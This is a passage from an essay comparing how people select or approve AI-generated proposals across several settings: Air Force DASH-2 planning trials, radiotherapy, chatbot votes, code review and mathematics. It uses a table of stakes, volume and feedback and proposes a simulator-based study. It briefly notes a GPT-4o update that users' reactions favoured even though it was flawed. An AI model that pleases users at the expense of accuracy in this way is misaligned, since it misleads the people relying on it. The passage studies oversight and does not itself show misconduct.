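The official figures describe only the options, and Henley's account does not record which plans the officers picked or how those plans would have turned out compared with the rejected ones. If 97% of a tool's plans are viable, an officer choosing at random will get a viable one 97% of the time, so her judgement matters mainly for finding the best of them. If only 70% are viable (the recommendation validity of one DASH-2 algorithm before a proposed adjustment), she also has to spot the faulty ones. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as about 80% of a solution and a good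 starting point. This suggests that officers may sometimes repair a plan instead of choosing one as it stands, which a record of their picks alone would not show.

### Stakes, volume and feedback

| Case | Cost of a bad choice | Volume | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | Harm to a patient | Two plans per patient | Dose within weeks, cure after years |
| Chatbot votes | Almost nothing for the voter | Two answers at a time | Often none |
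| GPT-4o release | Harm to many users | One update | Two days after full release |
| Code review | Faults in a product | Twice as many changes per reviewer | Days for a crash, perhaps years for poor structure |
| Mathematics | Wasted work and false results | 722 manuscripts at once | One day for the first error, far longer for most |
| Air Force trials | None in the trial, lives in a war | Ten plans in eight seconds | An assessment of viability |

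These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. But high stakes may make people more reluctant to accept AI proposals, while high volume may make them accept more readily. Physicians choosing between two plans became less willing to take the machine's plan when the patient was real. Engineers with twice as many changes to review approved more of them without comment. An officer in a war would face both pressures, with lives at stake and seconds to choose, and none of these cases shows how people choose in that situation.

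Quick feedback is useful only if it measures what matters. OpenAI had users' reactions almost immediately, but those reactions favoured the flawed update. An engineer can find out within days that a change crashes the product, but may not learn for years that it has made the program hard to maintain. If reviewers learn mainly from crashes, they will get better at catching changes that cause them, but may not get better at catching changes that make the program hard to maintain.

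The Air Force could make the missing comparison more easily than a hospital, where a doctor cannot give one patient two treatments. A simulator can run every plan on the menu, including the ones an officer rejected. Researchers could then compare her choice with the average plan and the best one, and repeat the test with more plans and less time to choose. The results would be only as good as the simulation, which would need to account for cloud cover.
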